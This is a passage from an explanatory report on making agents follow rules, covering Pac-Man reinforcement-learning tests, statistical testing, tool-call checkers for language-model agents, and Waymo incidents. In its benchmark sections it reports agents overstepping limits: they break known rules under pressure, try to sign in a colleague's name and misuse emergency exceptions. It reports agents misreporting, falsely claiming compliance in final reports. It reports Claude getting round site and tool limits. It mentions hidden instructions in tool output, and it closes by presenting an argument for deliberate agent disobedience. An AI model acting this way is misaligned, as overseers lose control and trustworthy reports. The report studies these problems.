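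A raw count of violations does not distinguish avoidable violations from unavoidable ones. In Adam and Eiter's network router tests, policy repair cut violations of the rule on high-priority items from 53 to 0 in one scenario, but only from 95 to 88 in another. In the second scenario, the overload mentioned earlier made violations unavoidable, so the small drop does not mean the repair failed.

Whether a violation was avoidable also depends on how far back the tester looks. Once edible ghosts trap Pac-Man, he has no permitted move, but in the 2022 maze he could have avoided the trap by winning without eating a power pellet.

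A count of violations also treats a robot that puts one wheel over the ward's threshold the same as one that drives up to a patient's bed. Testers can report each level of severity separately, or weight the violations by the designer's penalties.

Tests should count permitted acts separately from violations. In one 2022 test, the Pac-Man agent could eat ghosts freely once it had broken the rule against eating them. Over 1,000 games it ate 97 ghosts but committed only 55 violations, because the other 42 ghosts were permitted. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards also led the agent to commit more violations, since it ate only 43 ghosts when the rule included no such permission. However, a difference this large between 43 and 55 violations would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

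Finally, the tester needs to know how much task performance the agent gives up. A player that moved at random ate only 0.014 ghosts per game without any rule, so it complied better than the supervised agent, but it never won. The game score is also misleading on its own, because each ghost is worth 200 points, which favours the agent that breaks the rule most often.

### Pac-Man with a rule against eating ghosts

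Neufeld and colleagues published the most detailed of these Pac-Man experiments in July 2026. They used a maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points per food pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches him. The highest possible score is 1,795, of which 800 comes from eating each ghost twice. The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts, so he can earn at most 995 under it.

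They trained agents with two standard methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action directly. Each result below is an average over 20 separately trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

| Method | Rule | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
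|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| PPO | Vegan | 0.0048 | 89.2% | 839 |
| DQN | None | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| DQN | Vegan | 0.0089 | 93.1% | 869 |

The penalties removed more than 99.7% of the violations. Pac-Man still ate about one ghost every 208 games with PPO and about one every 112 games with DQN, or about 960 and 1,780 ghosts respectively over all 200,000 games.

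The score fell only because the agents earned fewer points from ghosts. Without the rule, ghosts accounted for about 742 of the DQN agents' 1,490 points, and everything else for 748. With the rule, the points from everything else rose to 867. The agents also won more games, perhaps because hunting ghosts is dangerous once the ghosts recover.

A second set of agents was allowed to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The PPO agents ate fewer orange ghosts than the DQN agents (0.024 per game compared with 0.053), but they also ate fewer blue ghosts (0.73 compared with 1.90) and scored lower (963 compared with 1,214). Neufeld and colleagues think PPO probably had more trouble telling the ghosts apart. Its agents broke the rule less often partly because they passed up ghosts they were allowed to eat.

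### Results when the rules conflict

The "hungry" rule requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before he reaches 100 points. Agents without rules ate many ghosts but missed this deadline in 65% to 73% of games. The table gives the results when the hungry rule took priority over others.

| Rules | Method | Games in which it missed the deadline | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
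| Hungry only | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83.2% |
| | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82.4% |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| Hungry and vegan, but blue ghosts allowed | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86.4% |
| | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89.4% |
| Hungry and vegan, and stand still after eating a ghost | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |
| | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |

In the second pair of rows, the rules conflict directly, and the hungry rule required most of the 1.03 ghosts that PPO agents ate per game. DQN agents won fewer than a fifth of their games, but they committed fewer avoidable violations than PPO agents. They ate more than one ghost in 0.4% of games, against 5.6% for PPO, and ate one despite missing the deadline in just under 1%, against 1.6% for PPO.

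The DQN agents missed the deadline in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9.3%. In the other half, the game must have ended before Pac-Man reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived. Neither violation count shows this pattern, which resembles the norm avoidance that Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues analyse in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agents may simply have played badly, but the violation count is the same either way.

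The penalties for this pair of rules came from a search that used PPO, which may be part of the problem. With the third rule added and new penalties, DQN won 77% of its games.

### Learning from images

In the experiments so far, the agents received 83 facts about the game, such as the ghosts' positions. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on screen images and the state of the automaton that tracks each rule.

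Under the vegan rule, these agents did better than the others, eating only one ghost in about 1,100 games. They did worse once the task required more than avoiding all ghosts. When they were allowed to eat blue ghosts, they ate 0.10 orange ones per game, compared with 0.053 for the other DQN agents. Under the hungry rule alone, they missed the deadline in 13.9% of games and won only 65%.

The best image-based setup for the hungry rule missed the deadline in 7.4% of games and won 86%. The best of several results tends to overstate performance because some of its success is luck, so Neufeld and colleagues trained and tested new agents after choosing their penalties, instead of reporting the best scores from the search. Agents trained on images found no good policy when the rules conflicted.

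### Comparison with other methods

The next table compares results under the vegan rule. The small maze is the one described above, and the larger one has 97 food pellets.

| Method | Maze | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties with PPO | Small | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Penalties with DQN | Small | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Small | 0.06 | 89% | 825 |
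| Policy repair | Small | 0.19 | 88% | 793 |
| Policy repair | Larger | 0.02 to 0.05 | 91% to 95% | 1,204 to 1,262 |
| Normative supervisor | Larger | 0.02 to 0.043 | 91% | 1,210 to 1,217 |

Agents trained with penalties committed the fewest violations in the small maze. Policy repair and OFTEN-DEEPRL, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' method for combining planning with training, both need an abstract model of the game. Penalties don't require this model, but the agents trained with them had to play more games.

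When agents were allowed to eat blue ghosts, the ranking was less clear. OFTEN-DEEPRL agents ate 0.03 forbidden ghosts per game and scored 1,139. They broke the rule less often than DQN agents and scored more than PPO agents.

The supervisor's results should not be ranked with the others, because ghosts are easier to avoid in the larger maze. With the same rule and the same number of ghosts, policy repair left 0.19 violations per game in the small maze but no more than 0.05 in the larger one.

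### How many trips without a violation are enough

Suppose the hospital wants to show that its robot enters the ward on at most 0.1% of trips. If the true rate is p and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.1%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

After n runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, uses this approximation, called the rule of three, to plan its tests.

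| Highest acceptable rate | Trips needed without a violation | Time at 20 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 4 years |

The robot has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Route C has a true risk of 0.1% per trip, which just meets the limit, but a robot using it would complete 2,995 trips without a violation only 5% of the time. With a tenth of that risk, it would pass 74% of the time.

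The hospital can also plan a longer test that allows a few violations. With one violation, it needs about 4,740 trips to support the same limit, and with two, about 6,300. It must choose the number of trips and the number of violations allowed before the test starts. If it keeps extending the test until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for agents that are likely to fail occasionally. If the expected rate is p and the acceptable margin of error is d, the test needs about

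n = 1.96² × p/d²

runs for 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 0.05% and a margin of the same size, that is about 7,700 trips. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is rough here because the robot would commit only about four violations in the whole test. At zero violations it breaks down completely and gives a margin of error of zero. *ANI-Gamut* therefore uses other intervals, named after Wilson and after Clopper and Pearson.

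A test that is too short should not count as a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing software agents, returns "inconclusive" if the confidence interval includes the required level. In its example, the required success rate is 85% and the lower end of the interval is 78.9%.

The 2022 Pac-Man tests show that short tests can easily mislead. In 100 games, an agent that was allowed to eat only orange ghosts ate one blue ghost. Neufeld and colleagues added rules to keep it out of dangerous squares, and it ate none in the next 100 games. But even if the agent were still likely to eat a blue ghost in 1% of games, it would have had a 37% chance of eating none in 100. In a later test of 1,000 games, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without the extra rules.

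### What the tested runs have to represent

These calculations assume that the tested trips are a random sample of the trips the robot will make. If 5% of its trips are at night and each carries a 2% risk, the night trips alone contribute 0.1% to its average risk per trip. Daytime tests will never detect this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing collections of test cases often do not reflect the conditions in which a system will operate.

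A test with many runs may also cover only a few agents. The 200,000 Pac-Man games behind each result came from only 20 trained agents, and games by the same agent share its faults. Even if all 20 had complied perfectly, up to 14% of agents trained in the same way could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. When a hospital retrains its robot, the result is a new agent that needs its own test.

A tester can compare two versions of an agent by giving both the same situations. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same faults at each level of its benchmark and examines the cases where one version caused damage and the other did not. This removes differences caused only by one version getting an easier test.

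Testing needs more care when a forbidden outcome takes several steps. Suppose the robot can reach a drug store only by getting through four locked doors. Testers place it in front of each door ten times, and it fails every time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if every failure sends the robot back to the first door, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of reaching the store within 169 attempts at single doors is at most 1%. If each door stays open after the robot gets through, the same results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts, because the robot no longer needs four successes in a row.

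Both figures depend on the assumption that the robot is never more likely to open a door in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this. The assumption fails if, for example, the robot learns something at one door that helps it open the next.

### Calculating the violation rate instead of estimating it

A designer can avoid sampling by using probabilistic model checking. This requires a Markov decision process that describes the whole environment, and a policy that a program can query in every state the agent can reach. The policy fixes the action in each state, so only the environment's transitions are random, and the program can calculate the probability of a violation.

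Suppose the robot is at a door and tries to drive past. At each attempt there is a 1% chance that somebody pushes it into the ward, a 79% chance that it gets past and a 20% chance that somebody blocks its way, in which case it tries again. If x is the probability that it ends up in the ward, then

x = 0.01 + 0.2x,

so x is 1.25%. A larger model has one such equation for each state, and the program solves them together. To estimate the same figure to within a tenth of its value by sampling, the hospital would need about 30,000 trips.

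Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses the model checker Storm to test small neural networks whose weights a language model has written. One experiment shows why checking individual actions isn't enough. The language model edited a network to match a list of optimal actions more closely. The edited network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the listed states but no longer met its safety requirement. The language model corrected the fault after one round of feedback from Storm.

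The designer does not always need exact probabilities, because Storm can also work with ranges (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). If the chance of a push is between 0.5% and 2%, and the chance of a blocked path is still 20%, the robot's risk at the door is between about 0.6% and 2.5%.

Model checking works best when the number of reachable states is small. In the small Pac-Man maze, each of the 55 food pellets can be eaten or uneaten, so the pellets alone have 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion, combinations. A checker can skip the many combinations that never occur in play, but the rest may still be far too many to check.

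Memory adds to the problem because, if an agent's choice depends on everything it has read so far, each history becomes a separate state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models, but only when the model chooses each action from the current state alone.

Like a filter, a model checker misses any risk that the designer's model leaves out, such as a side door to the ward. Real trips can reveal such a door, so a designer who uses model checking still has a reason to sample some.

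### What results from a game cannot show

The Pac-Man agents had advantages that a hospital robot lacks. During training, the game software correctly labelled when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost and which colour it was, so the penalties were always correct. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels could slow learning and lead to worse policies. The ghosts also moved at random, whereas people in a hospital change their behaviour as they get used to a robot, and some may try to misuse it.

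Agents that do well in a simple game may do worse in a harder version of it. In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi Objective*, Schiehl (2023) trained agents that learned not to break the rules in a simplified Pac-Man and won most of their games, but the agents did not do as well in a more complex version.

The rules were also few and clear. The 2026 experiments combined at most three, and the authors leave settings with more rules, such as driving, to future work. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that in an earlier Pac-Man study on teaching "ethical values", ethical behaviour presumably means not eating ghosts. A low violation count in such a study shows that an agent can learn a written rule, but it is not evidence that the agent would recognise a harm the rule leaves out.

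## Applying the methods to language-model agents and automated vehicles

A Pac-Man agent has only a few moves, and the game software detects every time the agent eats a ghost. A company that uses a language model to handle refunds, or that runs driverless taxis, cannot list everything its agent might do, and it may learn of a violation only when somebody outside the company complains.

### What changes when the agent works in text

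A language-model agent reads and writes text, and acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something such as send an email or refund an order. Its state is everything it has read and written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, so no program can work backwards through all the states the way a designer could with the hospital's corridors.

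Consequences are also harder to predict. The effect of an email depends on who reads it, and a command can behave differently on another company's server. The rule is often a sentence in a handbook, which the model has to find and interpret.

| Method | For the hospital robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete routes | List the permitted tools, and check each tool call before it runs |
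| Penalty | Subtract from the reward for each violation | Give violations a lower score during training |
| Cap | Limit the probability of a violation when choosing a route | Measure the violation rate in tests, and release the agent only if the rate is low enough |

Removal remains possible because the agent can change a database or move money only through a tool. A program between the model and the tool can refuse a call, whatever the model has written. The program does not stop the agent from breaking a rule in the text it writes to users, for instance by telling a customer somebody else's address.

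Penalties take effect earlier, while the developer trains the model. Suppose a refund agent earns 1 point for every refund it completes. Identity checks succeed for 90% of customers, so an agent that always checks earns 0.9 points on average, and one that always skips the check earns 1. If the grading program detects 20% of the skipped checks and deducts P points for each detection, skipping earns 1 − 0.2P on average. Checking scores higher only if P is above 0.5. The deductions stop after training, so the model has at best a tendency to check, and the developer has to measure its strength.

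A cap therefore becomes a test result. The company needs a new test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

### From a sentence to a check on tool calls

Suppose a shop's handbook contains the sentence "Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund." The agent has one tool that sends the customer a code and reports whether they entered it correctly, and another that refunds an order.

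The sentence does not settle whether a failed attempt counts, whether verifying one customer permits a refund to another, or how long a verification lasts. The shop decides that the customer who placed the order must pass the check, and that the result lapses when the conversation ends. The violation specification for each order is then

¬verified U refund,

where "verified" is true at the step when the order's owner passes. This has the same form as the ward rule, so the same three-state automaton can enforce it. In practice, the program can keep a list of customers who have passed and look up the order's owner before each refund.

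Suppose order 71 belongs to customer 12 and order 88 belongs to customer 40. The program would handle a conversation like this:

| Step | Tool call | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify customer 12 (wrong code) | It records nothing. |
| 2 | Refund order 71 | It blocks the call, because customer 12 has not passed. |
| 3 | Verify customer 12 (correct code) | It adds customer 12 to the list. |
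| 4 | Refund order 88 | It blocks the call, because customer 40 has not passed. |
| 5 | Refund order 71 | It allows the call. |

A simpler program that checked only for an earlier verification call would allow all three refunds. A program that required a successful verification, but did not check whose it was, would block step 2 and allow step 4.

The facts must come from records that the agent cannot write. If the agent filled in an "identity verified" field in the refund tool, the program would be testing the agent's claim, not the customer's identity. The check must also cover every tool that can move money. If the agent can issue store credit or cut the price of an order after payment, it can give the customer the same benefit without calling the refund tool.

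The check reduces refunds to impostors even if the agent usually follows the handbook. Suppose 1,000 people ask for refunds each day, 20 of them are impostors, and the identity tool wrongly accepts 0.5% of impostors. Without the check, an agent that verifies identity 98% of the time pays an impostor about once every two days. With the check, this happens about once every ten days, and only because of errors by the identity tool.

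The check turns away few additional genuine customers here. If the identity tool wrongly rejects 3% of genuine customers, the check turns away about 29 of them a day, but the agent would have turned away almost as many without the check by following the handbook. The check does much more harm when the identity tool breaks down, because it then blocks every refund.

### Systems that check rules while the agent runs

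Several systems from 2025 let a company write such checks without building each one from scratch. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund agent, the trigger is a refund call, the condition is that the check on the order's owner has not passed, and the response is to block the call. The response can also be milder, such as asking the user to confirm a transaction above a set amount or making the agent re-examine what it has done. The same format works for agents that run code, household robots and automated vehicles.

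*Progent* (2025) wraps the agent's tools in a layer that checks each call against a policy. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), these policies consist of conditional "allow" and "forbid" rules, and a designer can specify what happens after the system blocks a call. The aim is to give the agent only the access its current task requires. For instance, an agent that answers a question about delivery times does not need the refund tool.

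A language model can write a new Progent policy for each request and update it as the agent works. This saves effort but weakens the guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output may cause an update that loosens the restrictions. Policies written by hand avoid that risk, but their protection depends on people writing them correctly and completely.

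The refund rule concerns the order of calls, which is the subject of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). Its system, Agent-C, provides a language for rules about sequences of calls and the state of the tools. After each call, it updates its record of that state so that later checks can use it. Agent-C applies the rules while the model is still writing a call, so that the finished call complies, whereas most filters accept or reject a call after the model has written it. One version can go back and replace part of a call that conflicts with a rule, and another works without going back.

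Some rules depend on facts that no database holds, such as whether a message reveals something private. *ShieldAgent* (2025) handles these by planning a series of checks, using software tools to decide whether each condition in a rule is true, and testing the action against the rule. It stores successful series of checks and reuses them in similar cases. This method covers more rules than a list of verified customers can, but its labels come from judgments that may be wrong.

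Checking one tool call at a time can still leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task. A refund agent in that position can safely stop and alert a member of staff, but an agent that has copied half of a customer database to a new server may leave both copies unusable if it stops. The designer needs to plan for that before the agent starts.

### How often agents break a rule to finish a task

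Rule checks are most useful if agents would otherwise break the rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do, using 40 scenarios in which an agent has a performance target. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions demand the result outright and another in which the target only gives the agent a reason to cheat. Violation rates for 12 models ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most were 25% or higher.

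*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, also varies where the agent finds the rule. It has 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, with staff directories, documents and chat. In each one, the agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule. In one scenario, the agent has to pay out a research grant, but the finance procedure requires two signatures and the payment has only one. The agent can stop and report the missing signature, or it can use an emergency option that the procedure reserves for payments the bank has returned. Nobody is available to approve anything, so the agent complies only if it stops.

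In one version of each scenario, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the rule appears only in an internal document that the request mentions. Lee and colleagues ran both versions with and without pressure to finish. To apply pressure, they instructed the agent to keep working until the task was complete and sent up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early.

| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
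|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These figures are averages over 12 open-weight models, which varied widely. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%.

The agents rarely overlooked the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, a tool had displayed the rule before the agent first used a work tool. A second language model examined a sample of the runs and found that in 87 of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. Because they already recognised what was forbidden, better labels would not have prevented these violations.

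Pressure could have an effect without being persistent. Half of the runs that went wrong only under pressure did so before the first reminder, when the agent had seen only the initial instructions. Pressure also raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41 and the median amount of text the model had to process from 255,000 tokens to 934,000.

The tools in the benchmark blocked some violations but not others. In one run of the grant scenario, the agent tried to sign in an authorised colleague's name, and the signing tool rejected the attempt. After two more reminders, the agent used the emergency option. Checking whether the bank had really returned the payment would have prevented this, and the payment system should already have that information. When the user stated the rule in the request, the same model withheld the payment through all six reminders. In 52 of the 178 violations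 that the second model examined, an agent used a similar exception after the tools had blocked the normal route.

The agents' own reports are an unreliable record of violations. In 60 of the 178 violations, the agent falsely stated in its final report that it had complied, and it disclosed the violation in only 67. Lee and colleagues therefore counted violations from the tools' records and the final state of the server.

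They also ran a version of each scenario in which no rule blocked the task, to detect agents that complied by doing very little. One model, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools, so some of its compliance came from inactivity.

A company cannot infer its own violation rate from these results, because every task in the benchmark contains a conflict and most office work does not. If one office task in 50 contained a conflict, a violation rate of 43.6% on those tasks would mean violations in about 0.9% of all tasks. The results also don't show that GLM 5.3, the best of the 12 models, meets a 1% cap on violations when there is a conflict. It broke the document rule in 2 of 194 runs under pressure, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.2% even if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because each scenario appeared twice with different details. Lee and colleagues tested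 no closed models, so the figures do not cover the strongest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Tests that use invented organisations protect outsiders from an agent's mistakes, but some tests use the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what the company's model, Claude, did on other organisations' websites. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form it should not have. In others it got round limits on its tools or on the data it could reach. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

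Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal. It considered the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

The best-known case involved no obstacle. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that one page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and that Claude filled in a form stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Claude was completing an example task for the test, but the result was a false tip to the police.

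These cases show the weakness of blocking one action at a time, because an agent that is good at solving problems will look for another way to the same result. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off access to the live web, which every route depends on, in its internal evaluations. This prevents further incidents of this kind in those tests, but Anthropic can no longer use them to observe how the model behaves on live sites.

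### Writing and ranking traffic rules

An automated vehicle has fewer possible actions than a language-model agent, but it can rarely respond to a difficult rule by doing nothing, because stopping can itself be dangerous. For example, a vehicle that stops on a freeway can cause a crash.

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. Let "signal" mean that a stopped bus is showing either signal to the car. The violation specification is

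♢(signal ∧ pass).

A designer who concentrated on the duty to stop might instead write

¬stopped U (signal ∧ pass),

where "stopped" is true while the car stands still for that bus. This formula is true only if the car passes the bus without having stopped for it first. If a car stops, waits two seconds and then drives past the flashing lights, the first formula is true and the second is false, so the second would miss the violation.

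As with the rule on safe distance, much of the work is defining the terms. The car must tell a school bus from other buses and detect a stop arm that another vehicle may be blocking from view. It must also apply local law, which in many states doesn't require drivers on the far side of a divided highway to stop.

Traffic rules conflict, so a designer also has to rank them. Rulebooks, the priority lists mentioned earlier, are one way to do this, and the simulated lane change shows how an emergency can alter what the car should do. A strict ranking can produce odd results on the road. Suppose a car meets a lane closed for construction and has two choices:

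| Choice | Estimated risk of a collision | Enters the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through the closed lane | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Stop in the open lane and wait for a gap | 3 in 100,000 | No |

If avoiding collisions takes strict priority, the car enters the closure to avoid an extra collision risk of 2 in 100,000. If the two are weighted instead, it stays out unless a collision counts more than 50,000 times as much as entering a closure. The car can also easily underestimate the risk of entering a lane that looks empty, since crews close lanes partly because a worker might step out from behind a truck. A designer could keep the car out by deleting the closed lane from its options, provided it recognises the closure and can stop safely.

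### Waymo and stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driverless taxis because of a software defect. The defect could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass while the bus was still showing its signals, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, puts the recall at 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported that it had updated the software on all of them by 17 November 2025, before the formal recall.

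The violations continued, and in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

The update may have made violations less frequent even though most incidents came after it. Suppose Waymo's cars met 10,000 stopped school buses before the update and illegally passed 20, then met 60,000 afterwards and passed 30. The later period would contain 60% of the violations, although the rate had fallen by three quarters, from 0.2% to 0.05%. To judge the update, the regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

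Other violation counts depend on who was monitoring the vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March. But a citation requires someone to detect the violation and pursue it, so violations may have occurred since then without being cited.

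The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but this is only partly reassuring. Even if none of the 25 passes that the schools recorded ended in a collision, the chance of a collision could still be as high as 11% per pass, at 95% confidence.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Similar incidents had happened before, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways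 After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban covers carrying passengers and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US, its second halt to freeway rides in 2026. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

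The ban is a form of removal, imposed by a regulator and much broader than the rule it protects. It is meant to keep cars out of construction zones, but banning them from only those zones would have added little, since they were already not supposed to enter them. Freeways are easier to recognise than closures because they are on every map, while a closure may consist of cones that a crew put out an hour ago. With the cars banned from freeways, the state no longer has to rely on them to detect closures there. The ban also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well, and it does not address closures on city streets.

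### What outsiders can learn from the Waymo cases

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's published safety analyses.

Both records can be accurate, because one counts injuries and the other counts violations. A car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anyone. Cars also encounter stopped school buses and freeway closures on only a tiny share of their miles, so they could handle them badly with almost no effect on the average. And if a company gave half a million rides a week, even a rate of one violation per million rides would mean one about every two weeks.

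The incidents show that Waymo's methods did not make these violations impossible on real roads. The cars' internal design is not public, so it is unclear whether the company removes forbidden manoeuvres, penalises them in training or does both. Several faults could cause the same school-bus violation, but each would produce a different pattern across many cases.

| Possible fault | Where violations would be most common |
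|---|---|
| The car fails to detect the bus's signals | At night, in glare or behind other vehicles |
| The rule covers stopping but not waiting | After the car has already stopped once |
| The car weighs the rule against making progress | During long waits, or with traffic queuing behind |
| The car wrongly predicts that the bus is about to leave | Just after children have boarded, or when the bus moves slightly |

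The defect in the recall, passing after first slowing or stopping, fits the second row best, but the others remain possible. A car might stop correctly and then fail to detect the stop arm because another vehicle pulls up and blocks it, or its software might give more weight to progress the longer the car waits. An investigator could tell these explanations apart using the time, lighting, traffic and sensor data for each incident and for the buses that the cars treated correctly.

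## Deciding which rules to make unbreakable, and who answers for violations

Suppose the hospital fits the ward door with a lock that opens only when a nurse gives permission. The robot can no longer break the ward rule, and Route B becomes safe. Then one night a patient in the ward urgently needs the blood the robot is carrying, and the only nurse on duty can't leave the bedside to release the lock. The lock keeps the robot out, even though everybody at the hospital would want it to go in.

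### Reasons to make a violation impossible

A locked door is predictable, so nurses can plan their work around it without guessing how urgent a delivery must be before the robot takes a risk. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, report a common assumption that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. They add that policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes.

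Unlike a penalty, a constraint that an agent cannot break works even when nobody detects violations. In the law review article *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect detection to become harder as AI agents become more sophisticated and better at deception. Even when somebody discovers a harm, its cause may be hard to prove.

The strongest reason for making a rule unbreakable is that some harm is permanent. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to avoid lasting damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer can't return their call until the next day, which is too late. A court can award money afterwards but can't restore the prisoner's sight.

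If the harm can be undone, a system can take a middle course. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre describe systems that allow an action, check the result and reverse the action if it broke the rule. Suppose the rule is that nobody may roll a six. Ordinary regimentation has to ban rolling dice, but a system that checks afterwards can let people roll and cancel any sixes. Similarly, a shop could hold each refund for a day and cancel any that went to the wrong person.

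Other rules cannot be made unbreakable, because blocking actions can enforce a prohibition but can't force anyone to act. A library can't make it impossible to return a book late, and the hospital can't make it impossible for the robot to deliver late.

### Reasons to leave room for violations

Rules have exceptions that nobody listed. Singh and Singh describe *Ploof v. Putnam*, an early twentieth-century case from Vermont. Ploof was sailing with his family when a storm began, and he tied his boat to Putnam's dock without permission. Putnam's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock, so Ploof had not trespassed. If strangers had been unable to tie up at the dock at all, the family would have been just as exposed to the storm.

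Singh and Singh group the reasons for breaking a norm into four categories: the interests of the people the agent serves, those people's values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself. They judge such a reason in three ways, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a car drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, they ask whether a collision was imminent, whether the car believed it was, and whether it was sensible to risk several head-on crashes to avoid a minor one. A designer can list "avoiding a collision" as an exception in advance, but whether the risk is sensible depends on the traffic at that moment.

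Rule makers also make mistakes, and circumstances change after they write a rule. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat frequent violations as a sign that a norm is not working as intended, and suggest the system could then let the agents vote on changing it. If the hospital moves the patients out of the ward for building work, people will soon ignore the rule. A lock prevents those violations, so nobody learns from them that the rule is out of date.

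The hospital can recover some of this information by recording refusals. If the robot asks to enter 40 times a day and the nurses always agree, the rule is probably too strict. But this works only if the robot asks, and the backward calculation deletes risky options long before the robot reaches the door, leaving no refusals to count. The designer would instead have to calculate the best plan with and without the rule and compare their rewards.

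### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an intelligent agent should be able to break norms on purpose. In their view, designers can write a complete list of constraints only for small, controlled environments. They call intentional violations disobedience and distinguish four kinds.
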